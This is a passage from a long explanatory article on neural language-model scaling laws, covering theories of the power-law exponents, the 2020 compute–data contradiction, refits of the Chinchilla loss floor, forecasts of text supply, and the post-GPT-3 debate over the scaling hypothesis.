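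The forecaster was therefore right that developers could turn a language model into a capable agent. The sceptic also had a point, because developers did this by adding a great deal of training that rewarded models for completing tasks, not by text prediction alone. The test also has limited sets of moves and short horizons, so it provides little evidence about plans that last for years.

### Where do the power laws come from?

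If the same kind of curve appears for text, images and mathematics, there should be a general reason. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote both OpenAI papers, had proposed one with Utkarsh Sharma in April 2020. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives the curve's exponent from the number of independent ways the data can vary.

Suppose photographs of a statue differ only in camera angle and lighting brightness. Each photograph has thousands of pixel values, but those two numbers determine them all. The possible photographs form a two-dimensional surface in the much larger space of all images. Mathematicians call such a surface, of any dimension, a manifold.

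Now suppose that a network with $N$ parameters divides a manifold of dimension $d$ into about $N$ small pieces and fits a flat approximation in each. If each piece has width $s$, then $N \approx s^{-d}$. On a smooth curve, the error of a flat approximation grows as $s^2$. The reducible loss grows as the square of that error, or $s^4$, so

$$L - L_\infty \propto s^4 \propto N^{-4/d}.$$

The exponent is therefore about $4/d$. Halving the width of the pieces takes $2^d$ times as many parameters, which would explain why the curves stay smooth over such a wide range of sizes when $d$ is large.

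Sharma and Kaplan tested this with artificial data. A "teacher" network with random parameters and 2 to 19 inputs produced the answers, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it. The researchers estimated $d$ separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' internal states, and it closely matched $4/\alpha$. They then added the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. The exponent matched a dimension of six rather than the combined nine, as the theory predicts for a network that learns the parts separately. The theory also agreed well with results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but the trends on three other image collections were less clear.

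The theory did much worse on language. The January exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the internal states of a small GPT-2 model gave at least 90. The theory requires only that the exponent be at least $4/d$, where $d$ is the dimension, because data can have a simpler structure than its dimension suggests. The measurement is therefore compatible with the theory but does not confirm the predicted value. The researchers listed several possible reasons for the gap but did not know which was right.

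The gap is probably larger than it looked, because the theory describes the loss above the entropy, while the exponent of 0.076 comes from a fit to the total loss. Hoffmann and colleagues later found an exponent of 0.34 for the loss above the entropy, which lowers the implied dimension to about 12.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, again including Sharma and Kaplan, extended the argument to the amount of data. More examples cover the manifold more densely, so a new case lies closer to one the network has already seen. The paper also described a second kind of scaling, when one resource is fixed and the other is plentiful. The gap between the loss and its limit then shrinks in inverse proportion to the plentiful resource (the amount of data or the width of the network), whatever the data or the design. Experiments on several kinds of network and dataset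 confirmed this. The $4/d$ rule again worked for teacher and student networks, but Bahri and colleagues called the relationship "less clear" for standard image collections.

In their most informative experiments, grouping 100 classes of images into broader categories left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it considerably. This suggests that the exponent depends mainly on the structure of the inputs and much less on how they are labelled.

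Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that a theory of smooth surfaces applies to text, because tokens are discrete and don't obviously lie on a manifold. The objection isn't decisive, since Sharma and Kaplan measured dimension in the network's internal states, which are continuous. Barkeshli's team also ran experiments on random walks, and these raise a harder problem for theories that trace power laws in the loss to power laws in the data. The walks, among about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, contained no power law. A power law still fitted the Transformer's loss far better than an exponential curve did, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data.

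Counting explains part of this result. If a program only counted how often each step occurred, the gap between its loss and the entropy would shrink as a power law, in proportion to $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of steps it had seen. But counting does not explain why the Transformer's exponent for data was 0.75 instead of 1, or why there was a power law for model size at all.

The team then made the data gradually more like language. The exponent for model size fell from 0.98 for text generated only from the frequencies of token pairs to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer Transformer and about 0.50 for real text. Like the October results, these suggest that the form of the law is very general but its exponents depend on the data.

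No theory yet explains both. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three distinct explanations for scaling whose exponent depends on the data. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how such theories apply to real language models and what role training plays. That role may be central. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that small networks often fail because training cannot find a good solution, even when they have enough parameters to represent one. If researchers could find the ideal training method for each model size, the power law for size might disappear.

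## Where did the laws predict their own breakdown?

Two of the January 2020 laws, one for compute and one for data, contradict each other once training runs are large enough. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 PF-days, which turned out to be only a few times the compute used to train GPT-3. They also conjectured that the loss at that point, about 1.7 nats per token, might be close to the entropy of text. That conjecture has not held up well, but the contradiction led people to ask, two years before the 2022 correction, whether text would become the main constraint.

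### Two laws that cannot both hold

The compute law gives the lowest loss that a budget can buy. The data law gives the lowest loss that any model can reach with a given amount of text, however large it is and however long it trains. The allocation rule connects the two, because it gives the number of tokens that an efficient run processes:

$$D = 2 \times 10^{10}\,C^{0.27}$$

Here $C$ is compute in PF-days. Putting this formula into the data law gives a limit on the loss that falls as $C^{-0.026}$, while the loss predicted by the compute law falls as $C^{-0.050}$. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the predicted loss by 11 percent, but the extra text lowers the limit by only 6 percent. The table is calculated from the paper's constants.

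| Compute (PF-days) | Tokens processed | Loss promised by the compute law (nats) | Lowest loss the data law allows (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The last row is impossible. A model that has processed 830 billion tokens cannot do better than the best model anyone could train on that many tokens. Repeating text doesn't get around this limit, because the data law already allows for repetition. If some of the tokens are repeats, the model has trained on less distinct text, so the lowest loss it could reach is higher.

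The OpenAI team also reached the problem through its overfitting rule. To keep overfitting under control, the amount of text should grow with compute roughly as $C^{0.54}$, but under efficient training it grows with only about half that exponent. The team concluded that efficient training would eventually overfit even if it never used the same text twice.

### Where do the lines cross?

The crossover point is the budget at which the two laws give the same loss:

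$$\left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050} = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{2 \times 10^{10}\,C^{0.27}}\right)^{0.095}$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

$$0.978 - 0.050\ln C = 0.751 - 0.0257\ln C$$

so $\ln C \approx 9.3$ and $C$ is about 11,000 PF-days.

These constants come from a summary in the paper's appendix. The main text has a slightly different formula for the tokens, $4 \times 10^{10}\,C^{0.26}$, which moves the crossing by a factor of ten.

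| | Appendix constants | Main-text formula | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (PF-days) | 11,000 | 110,000 | 10,000 |
| Parameters | 1.2 trillion | 6 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Tokens | 250 billion | 800 billion | 1 trillion |
| Loss (nats per token) | 1.67 | 1.49 | 1.7 |

The published compute, model size and loss match the first column, but the number of tokens is closer to the second. The appendix constants are more consistent with the rest of the paper. For one PF-day, the paper's fit for model size implies about 22 billion tokens, not 40 billion. The difference matters because the lines meet at such a shallow angle that doubling the tokens, with the exponent unchanged, multiplies the compute at the crossing by about 15. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

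Training GPT-3 took 3,640 PF-days, so the lower estimate is only about three times its compute. The compute law requires adjusting GPT-3's compute for batch size, which could raise the multiple to as high as six. Even so, a developer who followed the 2020 rules could expect them to fail within one or two generations of models.

### Was 1.7 nats the entropy of text?

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* first gives a cautious interpretation, that the laws break down at or before the crossing. It then conjectures that if models cannot usefully grow past a trillion parameters without a different kind of data requirement, they may have extracted all the reliable information in text by that size. The loss at the crossing, 1.7 nats per token, would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of text. Tokens in OpenAI's text averaged 4.3 characters, so this is about 0.57 bits per character.

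The paper supports the idea by imagining a string of random tokens added to every passage. This would raise every model's loss by the same amount, and the useful measure would become the distance from the new floor. The crossing would still occur at the same compute and model size. The team therefore thought the crossing might be meaningful even if the loss curve began to level off first.

But the crossing depends on how slowly the allocation rule adds text, and the data law itself predicts losses below 1.7 nats, such as 1.17 for 10 trillion tokens. The crossing shows when one way of allocating compute runs short of text, not when there is nothing left to learn from text. Elsewhere in the paper, the team assumed that the minimum loss was much smaller than any it had reached. Its best models were then at about 2.3 nats, so a minimum of 1.7 would not have been much lower.

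### Why larger models run short of text

In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in models of small images. For 16×16 pictures, the best model size grew as $C^{0.74}$, so training efficiently on twice as much data took about 15 times the compute. When extended far enough, the compute law again predicted a loss below the data limit. The crossing point was very sensitive here too, moving a long way when the exponent for model size changed by 5 percent.

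The team then plotted each model's loss during training against the number of tokens it had seen, alongside the data law, which gives the lowest loss possible with that many tokens. As models grew, their curves approached this limit without passing it. A possible explanation is that a small model learns only part of what it could from a passage, so enlarging the model is an efficient way to learn more from the same text, while a very large model already learns nearly everything it can the first time. If so, the main way to lower a very large model's loss further is to find more text.

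On this account, the compute law is steep because small models use data so inefficiently. Near the crossing, the law should bend and follow the data limit. The best balance between model size and data would then change, perhaps to the one given by the overfitting rule. Henighan and colleagues offered this as a plausible hypothesis and said they were not certain how the contradiction would resolve.

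A blogger who had already pointed out the problem in the January paper explained the idea at length soon afterwards, comparing training to mining. At first, buying better machinery is worthwhile because the old machines leave most of the ore behind. Once the machinery recovers almost all of it, only a bigger quarry will yield more. The blogger also connected this to the rule that training should stop about 10 percent above the converged loss. If a model is already within that margin after one pass through its text, the rule no longer offers a useful trade-off.

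GPT-3 seemed to have reached this stage. OpenAI's October fit for language gives a loss of 1.73 nats at GPT-3's compute budget. The January data law gives a limit of 1.64 for 300 billion tokens, so GPT-3 was only about 6 percent above it. The comparison is approximate, because GPT-3 trained on somewhat different text and used a context twice as long. Henighan and colleagues estimated that these differences could shift the limit by about 2 percent.

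### Was there enough text to continue?

The blogger concluded that developers would soon spend more of each additional unit of compute on data and less on model size. The blogger also concluded that scaling up on text alone would not remain productive much past GPT-3, because there was not enough text. By the blogger's count, GPT-3 had used about 238 billion distinct tokens. All of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 410 billion, which the blogger treated as practically all the text in existence. The blogger therefore expected that a noticeably smarter successor would also have to learn from images or other media.

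One reply was that specialised collections could supply much more than the blogger assumed. Besides code, GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, holds documentation in many languages, fault reports and arguments about fixes, all of which draw on common sense and knowledge of the world. A model trained on hundreds of gigabytes of this material might learn to reason about as well as one trained on web pages. On this view, the main advantage of Common Crawl was that somebody had already collected it.

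The blogger accepted that such collections would help, but thought they would be a poor substitute for a larger web. Researchers have to find each collection themselves, so they miss subjects they wouldn't think to look for, which a general crawl covers.

The other proposal was to choose text more carefully, for instance by using a small model to discard passages that are too easy to predict. This makes each remaining token more useful, but it works only when there is more text than a model can process in one pass. The blogger expected that surplus to disappear soon. Another participant pointed out that the hardest passages to predict are often noise or in a language the model barely knows, so it might be better to pick passages on which a smaller model had improved quickly.

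A third participant gave an example of a weakness that average loss can hide. GPT-3 could not reliably answer a question about the compass direction from one thing to another, presumably because people seldom write such things down. Someone later reported that GPT-3 answered it easily, probably because OpenAI had since trained it to follow instructions. Whatever the cause, a gap like this could be fixed without more web text.

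### What happened at the crossing

Megatron-Turing NLG came closest to testing the original prediction. It used about 9,900 PF-days of compute, estimated as $6ND$, and was trained on 270 billion tokens. The crossing calculated from the appendix constants is at 11,000 PF-days and 250 billion tokens. However, Megatron-Turing NLG had less than half the predicted number of parameters, and one model cannot show whether a curve has bent.

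After the correction of March 2022, developers stopped following the scaling path that led to the crossing. Llama 3 70B was trained in 2024 with about 73,000 PF-days of compute, about 20 times as much as GPT-3 and well past the lower estimate of the crossing. It used 15 trillion tokens, 60 times the 250 billion that the 2020 laws assigned to that point. The blogger and the OpenAI team were right that data would need to grow much faster. Nobody has shown what would happen to a model trained past the crossing on only 250 billion tokens.

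The correction also removes most of the contradiction. If data grows as $C^{0.5}$ instead of $C^{0.27}$, the limit set by the January data law falls as $C^{-0.0475}$, almost as fast as the compute law's $C^{-0.050}$, so any crossing would be far beyond any conceivable compute budget.

This kind of contradiction cannot arise in the equation of Hoffmann and colleagues. The limit set by the data is the loss of an infinitely large model, for which the model-size term is zero. For a real model that term is always positive, so the predicted loss is always above the limit. With the best split of compute, the model-size and data terms shrink at the same rate, and the curves for the two laws never cross. The January team's combined equation for model size and data also kept the predicted loss above the limit. The contradiction came from extending a separately fitted compute law beyond the range of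 the experiments.

The blogger's forecast about text was wrong. The 410 billion tokens were OpenAI's filtered selection from Common Crawl, not the whole archive. By early 2022 DeepMind had about 10.5 terabytes of text and code, or roughly 2.5 trillion tokens at 4.3 bytes each. GitHub contributed 3.1 terabytes, more than any other source, so the blogger was right about specialised collections. But Chinchilla needed little specialised text. Only 4 percent of its training text came from GitHub, and most of the rest came from general web pages and books.

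### Did the curve bend?

Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each level of compute on log-log axes and saw that the points curved. When they fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the points, the slopes differed, with smaller returns to compute at larger scales. They left the curvature for later work, but noted that it might mean that even smaller models were best for very large compute budgets.

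The same blogger suspected that this was the expected change from the compute law to the slower data law. A larger model learns faster and can reach a lower final loss. The speed advantage fades once models learn almost everything from a single pass, and the lower final loss gives a smaller return by itself. The blogger added that faulty learning-rate schedules had probably made OpenAI's results on small datasets look too poor, so the true data law was flatter than the published one.

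The floor is a simpler explanation for at least part of the bend. With Epoch AI's constants for the 2022 equation, the reducible part of the loss falls as $C^{-0.18}$, but the slope of the total loss shrinks from 0.070 at 3 nats to 0.031 at 2.2 nats. At about 2.5 nats it is 0.050, the exponent OpenAI published. A straight line could therefore fit OpenAI's results well even though the underlying curve was bending. The bend is evidence against extending that line, but it only weakly supports the blogger's explanation.

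### The same experiments, several floors

The floor in the 2022 equation was 1.69 nats. Hoffmann and colleagues described it as the loss of an ideal predictor, which "should correspond to the entropy of natural text." Its closeness to the 1.7 nats that OpenAI had guessed from the crossing was mostly luck. The two teams used different text and different vocabularies, and a later reanalysis of the 2022 experiments gave a different floor.

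Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have DeepMind's data when they refit the equation in *Chinchilla Scaling*, an Epoch AI study, so they recovered it from a graph in DeepMind's paper. Each run was a coloured dot whose position gave the model's size and compute, and whose colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. From 240 of these runs, they estimated a loss floor of 1.82 nats, with a standard error of 0.03.

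The difference in fit had two causes. DeepMind had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical run. More seriously, its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best answer, because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this.

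*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another refit, which uses only runs below $10^{21}$ operations. The estimated loss floor is 1.91 nats when the fit minimises errors in the loss and 1.89 nats when it minimises errors in the logarithm of the loss.

| Fit to DeepMind's experiments | Runs | Floor (nats per token) | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | over 400 | 1.69 | 0.28 |
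| Besiroglu and colleagues | 240 | 1.82 | 0.37 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, logarithm of loss | 217 | 1.89 | 0.44 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, loss | 217 | 1.91 | 0.46 |

The estimated floor and exponent rise together, because a high floor approached quickly can look much the same over the range of the experiments as a low floor approached slowly. The two fits imply different amounts of remaining improvement, however. Chinchilla was 0.23 nats above the floor under the original constants but 0.16 nats above it under those of Besiroglu and colleagues, which reduced the apparent room for improvement by about a third.

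In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much this ambiguity matters. They fitted the 2022 equation to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, the alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this spread came from imperfect fitting programs, because the standard method had missed the best possible fit by 2 to 180 percent. But better programs would not remove all of the spread. In an artificial example, two fits within 1 percent of the best still gave answers that differed by a factor of 75.

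### Why a fitted floor is not the entropy of language

Whether the predicted loss has a floor depends on the formula chosen. OpenAI's 2020 fits for language had no floor, while Hoffmann and colleagues assumed a constant term, which gave their formula one. That floor equals the entropy of the text only if the rest of the formula also holds far outside the range of the experiments.

A loss floor measured per token also depends on the vocabulary, because longer tokens are harder to guess. A floor of 1.69 nats per token is 0.42 nats per character if tokens average four characters, but 0.34 if they average five. Researchers comparing models with different vocabularies therefore often report loss per byte. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) measures how the entropy of a collection of text changes as its tokens become longer.

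Even per byte, entropy varies with the kind of text. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on code from GitHub, 0.67 on web pages and 1.11 on mathematics problems. A model's average loss can't be lower than the entropy, so these figures are upper limits on the entropy of each kind of text. The entropy of code is therefore at most about half of Chinchilla's loss on web pages. The lowest possible loss on a mixed collection depends on how much of each kind it contains, and a developer can lower it just by adding code.

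Context length has a similar effect, because the next token is easier to guess after a long passage than after a few words. Cagnetta and colleagues found that different kinds of network, given enough text, agreed on how quickly the uncertainty fell as the context grew, so the decline seems to be a property of the text rather than the network. A floor measured with a short context is therefore too high for a model that can read a whole book.

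*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for web pages collected in August 2026, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. For small models that read educational web pages 512 bytes at a time, it uses 0.411. With tokens of 4.3 bytes, the two floors would be about 1.4 and 1.8 nats per token. The 2020 guess of 1.7 lies between them, so it was a reasonable order of magnitude, but it was not a measurement of a property shared by all English text.

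### Is the text running out?

Estimates of the supply of text have grown since 2020. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites an estimate of about 400 trillion tokens of high-quality text written by people, nearly 1,000 times the 410 billion that the blogger had treated as almost all there was.

Training by the 2022 rule uses up text quickly, however. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, more than half of that stock of text, and $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ operations, about 40,000 times GPT-3's compute. On these figures, a developer would have enough text to train a model far larger than GPT-3 without repeating any of it.

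In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast the demand for text and the supply. If current trends continue, they expect the largest training sets to be about as big as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers keep overtraining, which means training small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* reports a forecast of 2028, or 2026 with heavy overtraining.

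A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If compute grows fourfold a year, the 2022 rule doubles the training text each year. Starting from the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 in 2024, training sets would reach 400 trillion around the beginning of 2029. Under the 2020 rule, the same growth in compute would increase the text by only about 45 percent a year, so the supply of text seemed a distant constraint until the 2022 correction made it a practical concern.

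These dates are estimates of when developers would use all the available text, not of when progress would stop. Villalobos and colleagues list three ways progress could continue: text generated by models, learning from fields with more data, and methods that learn more from each token. Kim and colleagues tried the third in their experiments with heavy regularization and ensembles, which suggest that the data law of any period depends partly on the training methods of the time. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* argues, however, that generated text lacks the variety of human writing, which could limit its use for training general models.

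Specialised data is also now a normal part of training. For example, Delphi, a family of models openly released in 2026, was trained on a mix of web pages, code and mathematics. The reply about GitHub was closer to later practice than the forecast it answered.

### Are the gains from pre-training slowing?

Gains from pre-training were always going to shrink if the loss on text can't fall below some minimum above zero. Chinchilla's loss should be about 1.97 nats according to the 2022 equation with Epoch AI's constants. Ten times the compute, divided optimally between model size and training data, would lower it by about 0.05 nats. The next tenfold increase would lower it by 0.035, and the one after that by 0.023. The 2020 compute law predicted an 11 percent reduction for each tenfold increase, or about 0.2 nats from the same starting point.

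Each step removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, as the law predicts. The absolute reductions therefore shrink, and a developer who looks only at total loss would call this a slowdown. In a real slowdown, loss would fall more slowly than the law predicts, but this is hard to detect because the floor is uncertain. If the true floor is lower than the fitted one, the reducible loss is larger than estimated and each step removes a smaller share of it.

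The public evidence does not show that gains from scale stopped suddenly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the losses of 77 public models on web text from August 2026. Within each model family, the losses fit a power law above a common floor, with exponents from 0.19 to 0.31. This included Qwen2.5, which extends to 72 billion parameters. Delphi's developers reported that their own scaling law held at 300 times the compute they had used to fit it.

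Neither result settles the question for the largest models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assumed the floor rather than measuring it, and their models are much smaller than the largest commercial systems. Leading laboratories rarely publish the loss, compute and training text of their best models together, so outsiders cannot check whether those models still follow the curve. A better product is not enough to show that they do, because developers also improve the data and train models further after pre-training.

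## How did the scaling hypothesis spread after GPT-3?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that making simple networks much larger, with data to match, is enough or nearly enough for general intelligence. The January 2020 laws describe how a model's loss falls and don't include this claim. They drew little public discussion until people could try GPT-3 for themselves. Over the next two years, the hypothesis, previously held by a few enthusiasts, became part of the largest AI companies' plans. Essays, a newsletter and online forums did much to spread it.

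### From a quiet paper to a public argument

The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research edited by Rohin Shah, covered the scaling laws in issue 87 (early 2020) and GPT-3 in issue 102. Gwern also knew of the laws, but still expected the trend to fail before models reached GPT-3's size.

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on May 28, 2020, without a blog post or press campaign. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Gwern recalls that many people scoffed at the waste of training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on standard tests. Opinion changed after OpenAI gave outsiders limited access in summer 2020. Users shared the model's poems and jokes and got it to operate a web browser. Within about half a year, the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying that the result had been obvious all along.

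GPT-3's writing samples seem to have persuaded more people than the scaling curves did. Gwern remarked in 2020 that the model's scores on the usual language tests gave no reason to expect writing of that quality.

Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Gwern's essay directed readers to r/MLScaling, a Reddit forum on scaling research. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that formed in mid-2020, set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. In July 2021 Shah summarised Gwern's essay for safety researchers in *AN #156: the Scaling Hypothesis* and called the hypothesis "easily the most important" one for forecasting AI. Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving his own views, thought the hypothesis had shortened people's forecasts more than it had changed their research.

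### The blessings of scale

*The Scaling Hypothesis* has the same date as the GPT-3 paper, but Gwern kept revising it, and it includes notes from later in 2020 and from 2025. Its central observation is that problems with neural networks often disappear when the network, the dataset and the compute are all large enough, which Gwern calls the "blessings of scale". In most research, small problems are easy and large ones are hard, but he argues that in deep learning, a task that a small network fails at may become easy for a huge one.

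One of his examples comes from video games. An agent trained on hundreds of levels learns them one by one and gets worse at others, but an agent trained on thousands begins to cope with levels it has never seen. Another example comes from robotics, where OpenAI trained a network to control a robot hand in millions of randomly varied simulations. The network learned to test how its current surroundings behaved and adjust to them, without being programmed to.

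Gwern's explanation is that "neural nets are lazy". Memorising a list of sums takes less learning than working out how to add, so a network trained on only a few sums will memorise them. Once the training text contains more sums than the network can store, a general method of addition predicts them better and takes up less room. On this account, large and varied datasets force a network to generalise, and its large size makes this possible.

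Shah counted about 25 examples in Gwern's essay of large models succeeding. They cover many kinds of network and task, which makes coincidence unlikely. However, Gwern chose them because they worked and did not collect comparable cases in which scale failed to help. The examples also involve different kinds of scale, such as more levels, larger batches or deeper networks. They are good evidence that researchers often gave up on simple methods too early, but they don't show how often scaling up a simple method will succeed.

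### The strong and weak hypotheses

Gwern distinguished two versions of the scaling hypothesis by how much researchers still have to invent. According to the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, such as the Transformer, they can simply train larger and larger networks. Sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on many tasks. Gwern attributed this view to OpenAI, particularly to Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who led research there and later co-founded Anthropic.

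The weak hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, is that researchers must first find the right algorithms for abilities such as memory, exploration and planning, roughly one brain module at a time, and can then scale up each module. On this view, no special ingredient separates people from other mammals, so anyone who built an AI as capable as a rat could reach human level by making it bigger.

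Gwern inferred these positions from each lab's research and its leaders' public remarks. He was fairly confident about Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, but unsure what Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg thought. The labels are therefore more useful for describing two research strategies than for recording what people at either company believed.

Even the strong hypothesis requires someone to find an architecture that scales. Gwern played this down, suggesting that older recurrent networks would probably have worked too and that the Transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. But Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a large efficiency gap between LSTMs and Transformers, and a gap that large can determine whether anyone ever runs the experiment.

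When Gwern first took an interest in AI in 2004, the scaling hypothesis reminded him of numerology. As late as 2020, he thought that results from models such as Google's T5 and Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG showed the scaling curves starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and still followed the trend. His essay is persuasive partly because his prediction would have counted against the hypothesis if it had come true, and he changed his mind when it didn't.

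### What the laws predicted, and what they didn't

The fitted laws predicted GPT-3's loss well, but not its ability to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which Gwern calls meta-learning. His essay relies on this ability at least as much as on the curves, because it looked like the beginning of general intelligence and nobody had designed it. Yet he describes it as "unpredicted" and knew of nobody who had forecast with numbers when it would appear.

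The same issue came up later in an online debate about whether AI progress is predictable. One side said that competent observers in 2018 could have foreseen GPT-3 by extending the trends on charts. The other side asked for a forecast from 2018 that a model of about GPT-3's size could learn from a few examples, and nobody could produce one. The first side replied that performance on standard language tests had improved steadily, which was true but didn't answer the question.

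GPT-3 was awkward for sceptics of the scaling hypothesis, most of whom had not expected it. But the hypothesis also gave limited help in forecasting what larger models would be able to do. Gwern complained in December 2020 that almost no researcher would say publicly what a model with 1 trillion or 100 trillion parameters could do. In his own essay, he asks what a larger model would learn and answers "I don't know."

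He could calculate the loss, but he mixed up the units. He gives GPT-2's loss as about 3.3 and GPT-3's as 1.73, and concludes that GPT-3 halved it. The first number is in bits, since he took it from a base-2 logarithm, but the second comes from OpenAI's formula, which gives nats. GPT-2's loss in nats was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by only about a quarter. By the same formula, another thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss to 1.24 nats, a further reduction of 28 percent. The correction does not obviously hurt his case, because if a reduction of a quarter brought such a large change in ability, smaller reductions matter more than he thought.

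In a footnote, Gwern extended the scaling trend to human-level performance. He guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person, which would put people at 0.86 nats per token. By the formula, reaching that level would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the compute used for the largest models continued to double every 3.4 months, someone could train such a model by 2027. Waiting for better hardware and algorithms to bring the cost down to about a billion dollars would delay it until 2038.

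Gwern himself called this extrapolation irresponsible, and later estimates of the irreducible loss give a specific reason to distrust it. The estimates for web text come from different collections, but all are far above the 0.86 guessed for human performance, and people can't achieve a loss below the entropy of text any more than models can. Either that guess was much too low or the fitted estimates are much too high.

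### "GPT-3: a disappointing paper"

The best-known dissent came within days, when nostalgebraist (2020) complained in "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. He had fine-tuned GPT-2 on at least 11 collections of text and ran a Tumblr account with more than 5,000 posts generated by the model. He thought GPT-2 had already shown that a large Transformer could pick up an impressive command of language. The GPT-3 paper focused mostly on benchmark scores, which were often worse than those of smaller models fine-tuned for each task.

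He mainly disputed the claim that GPT-3 learns from its prompt. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, one worked example improved the score, but further examples made little difference. He had at first missed another graph, which showed larger models gaining more from extra examples. The arithmetic tests puzzled him even more, because OpenAI had put 50 solved sums before each question, far more than someone who can add would need to work out the task.

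He saw two possible explanations. GPT-3 might have learned ordinary arithmetic during training, in which case the examples only told it which task to do. Or it might be able to work out the rules of an unfamiliar formal system on the spot, which would be astonishing for a language model. He later proposed distinguishing between them by testing GPT-3 on invented kinds of arithmetic in which the symbols mean something else. A model with general reasoning should do nearly as well on these as on ordinary arithmetic.

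In the comments he made a more damaging argument, based on the task-by-task graphs in the paper's appendix. Loss fell smoothly as the models grew, but scores on individual tasks improved much less regularly. On several reading-comprehension tests, and on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, scores had almost levelled off below those of fine-tuned models. On other tests the results were too noisy to show a trend. Averaging the scores hid these differences. If he was right, nobody could infer general ability directly from the scaling laws, even if the laws predicted loss well.

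Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, replied that the lack of novelty was the point. OpenAI had predicted that the same architecture would become more capable as it grew, he said, and had now confirmed it. Because of that confirmation, another commenter's confidence that language models would keep scaling rose from 60 to 90 percent, and their estimate of the chance of some kind of transformative AI within five years rose from about 20 to 30 percent. Gwern was less patient and compared nostalgebraist to a nitpicking peer reviewer.

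A commenter called dxu replied to the argument about individual tasks that flat performance did not prove a model had reached its limit. On some tasks, performance had stayed flat through several model sizes and then jumped. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, hardly changed between 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters but were much higher at 175 billion. Arithmetic was poor up to 6.7 billion parameters and then improved quickly. Nostalgebraist re-examined the graphs and decided that most of these jumps looked like noise. There were only eight models and one run of each, too little data to settle whether the jumps were real.

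dxu also objected that nostalgebraist had not said in advance what results would have impressed him. This was fair, but it applied to nearly everyone in the debate.

I think nostalgebraist read the paper's evidence more carefully than his critics did, but they made the better forecast. He had expected that people would always prefer fine-tuning to prompting. Someone soon closed half the gap on WiC just by writing a better prompt. In a later review of his own post, he admitted that he had not realised OpenAI was serious about prompting as a practical method, and that its decision to sell access to the model "blindsided" him. He also withdrew his claim that this was about the least interesting Transformer paper imaginable in 2020, but still thought the term "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion. Today most people use language models by typing instructions, although developers first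 fine-tune the models to follow them.

LessWrong readers were already unusually willing to believe in scaling in 2020. Gwern remembers disappointment as the consensus that year, but on LessWrong the post received many downvotes, and the most popular comment disagreed with it.

### Extending the benchmark scores

Other LessWrong posts tried to predict what a larger GPT could do. *Predictions for GPT-N* asks whether enlarging GPT-3 would be enough to make it an "oracle", a system that can answer almost any question. It assesses, mostly by eye, how scores on the 63 benchmarks in OpenAI's appendix (counting subtypes) changed with model size. The post warns that eight model sizes are too few for confident predictions.

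*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* takes a similar approach with more attention to method. It notes that the benchmarks differ from the task the models were trained on, so OpenAI's laws don't directly predict benchmark scores. A forecaster has to fit a second trend, from loss or size to test scores, using much less data. Gwern had more casually judged from the graphs that a model with 10 trillion parameters would solve WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

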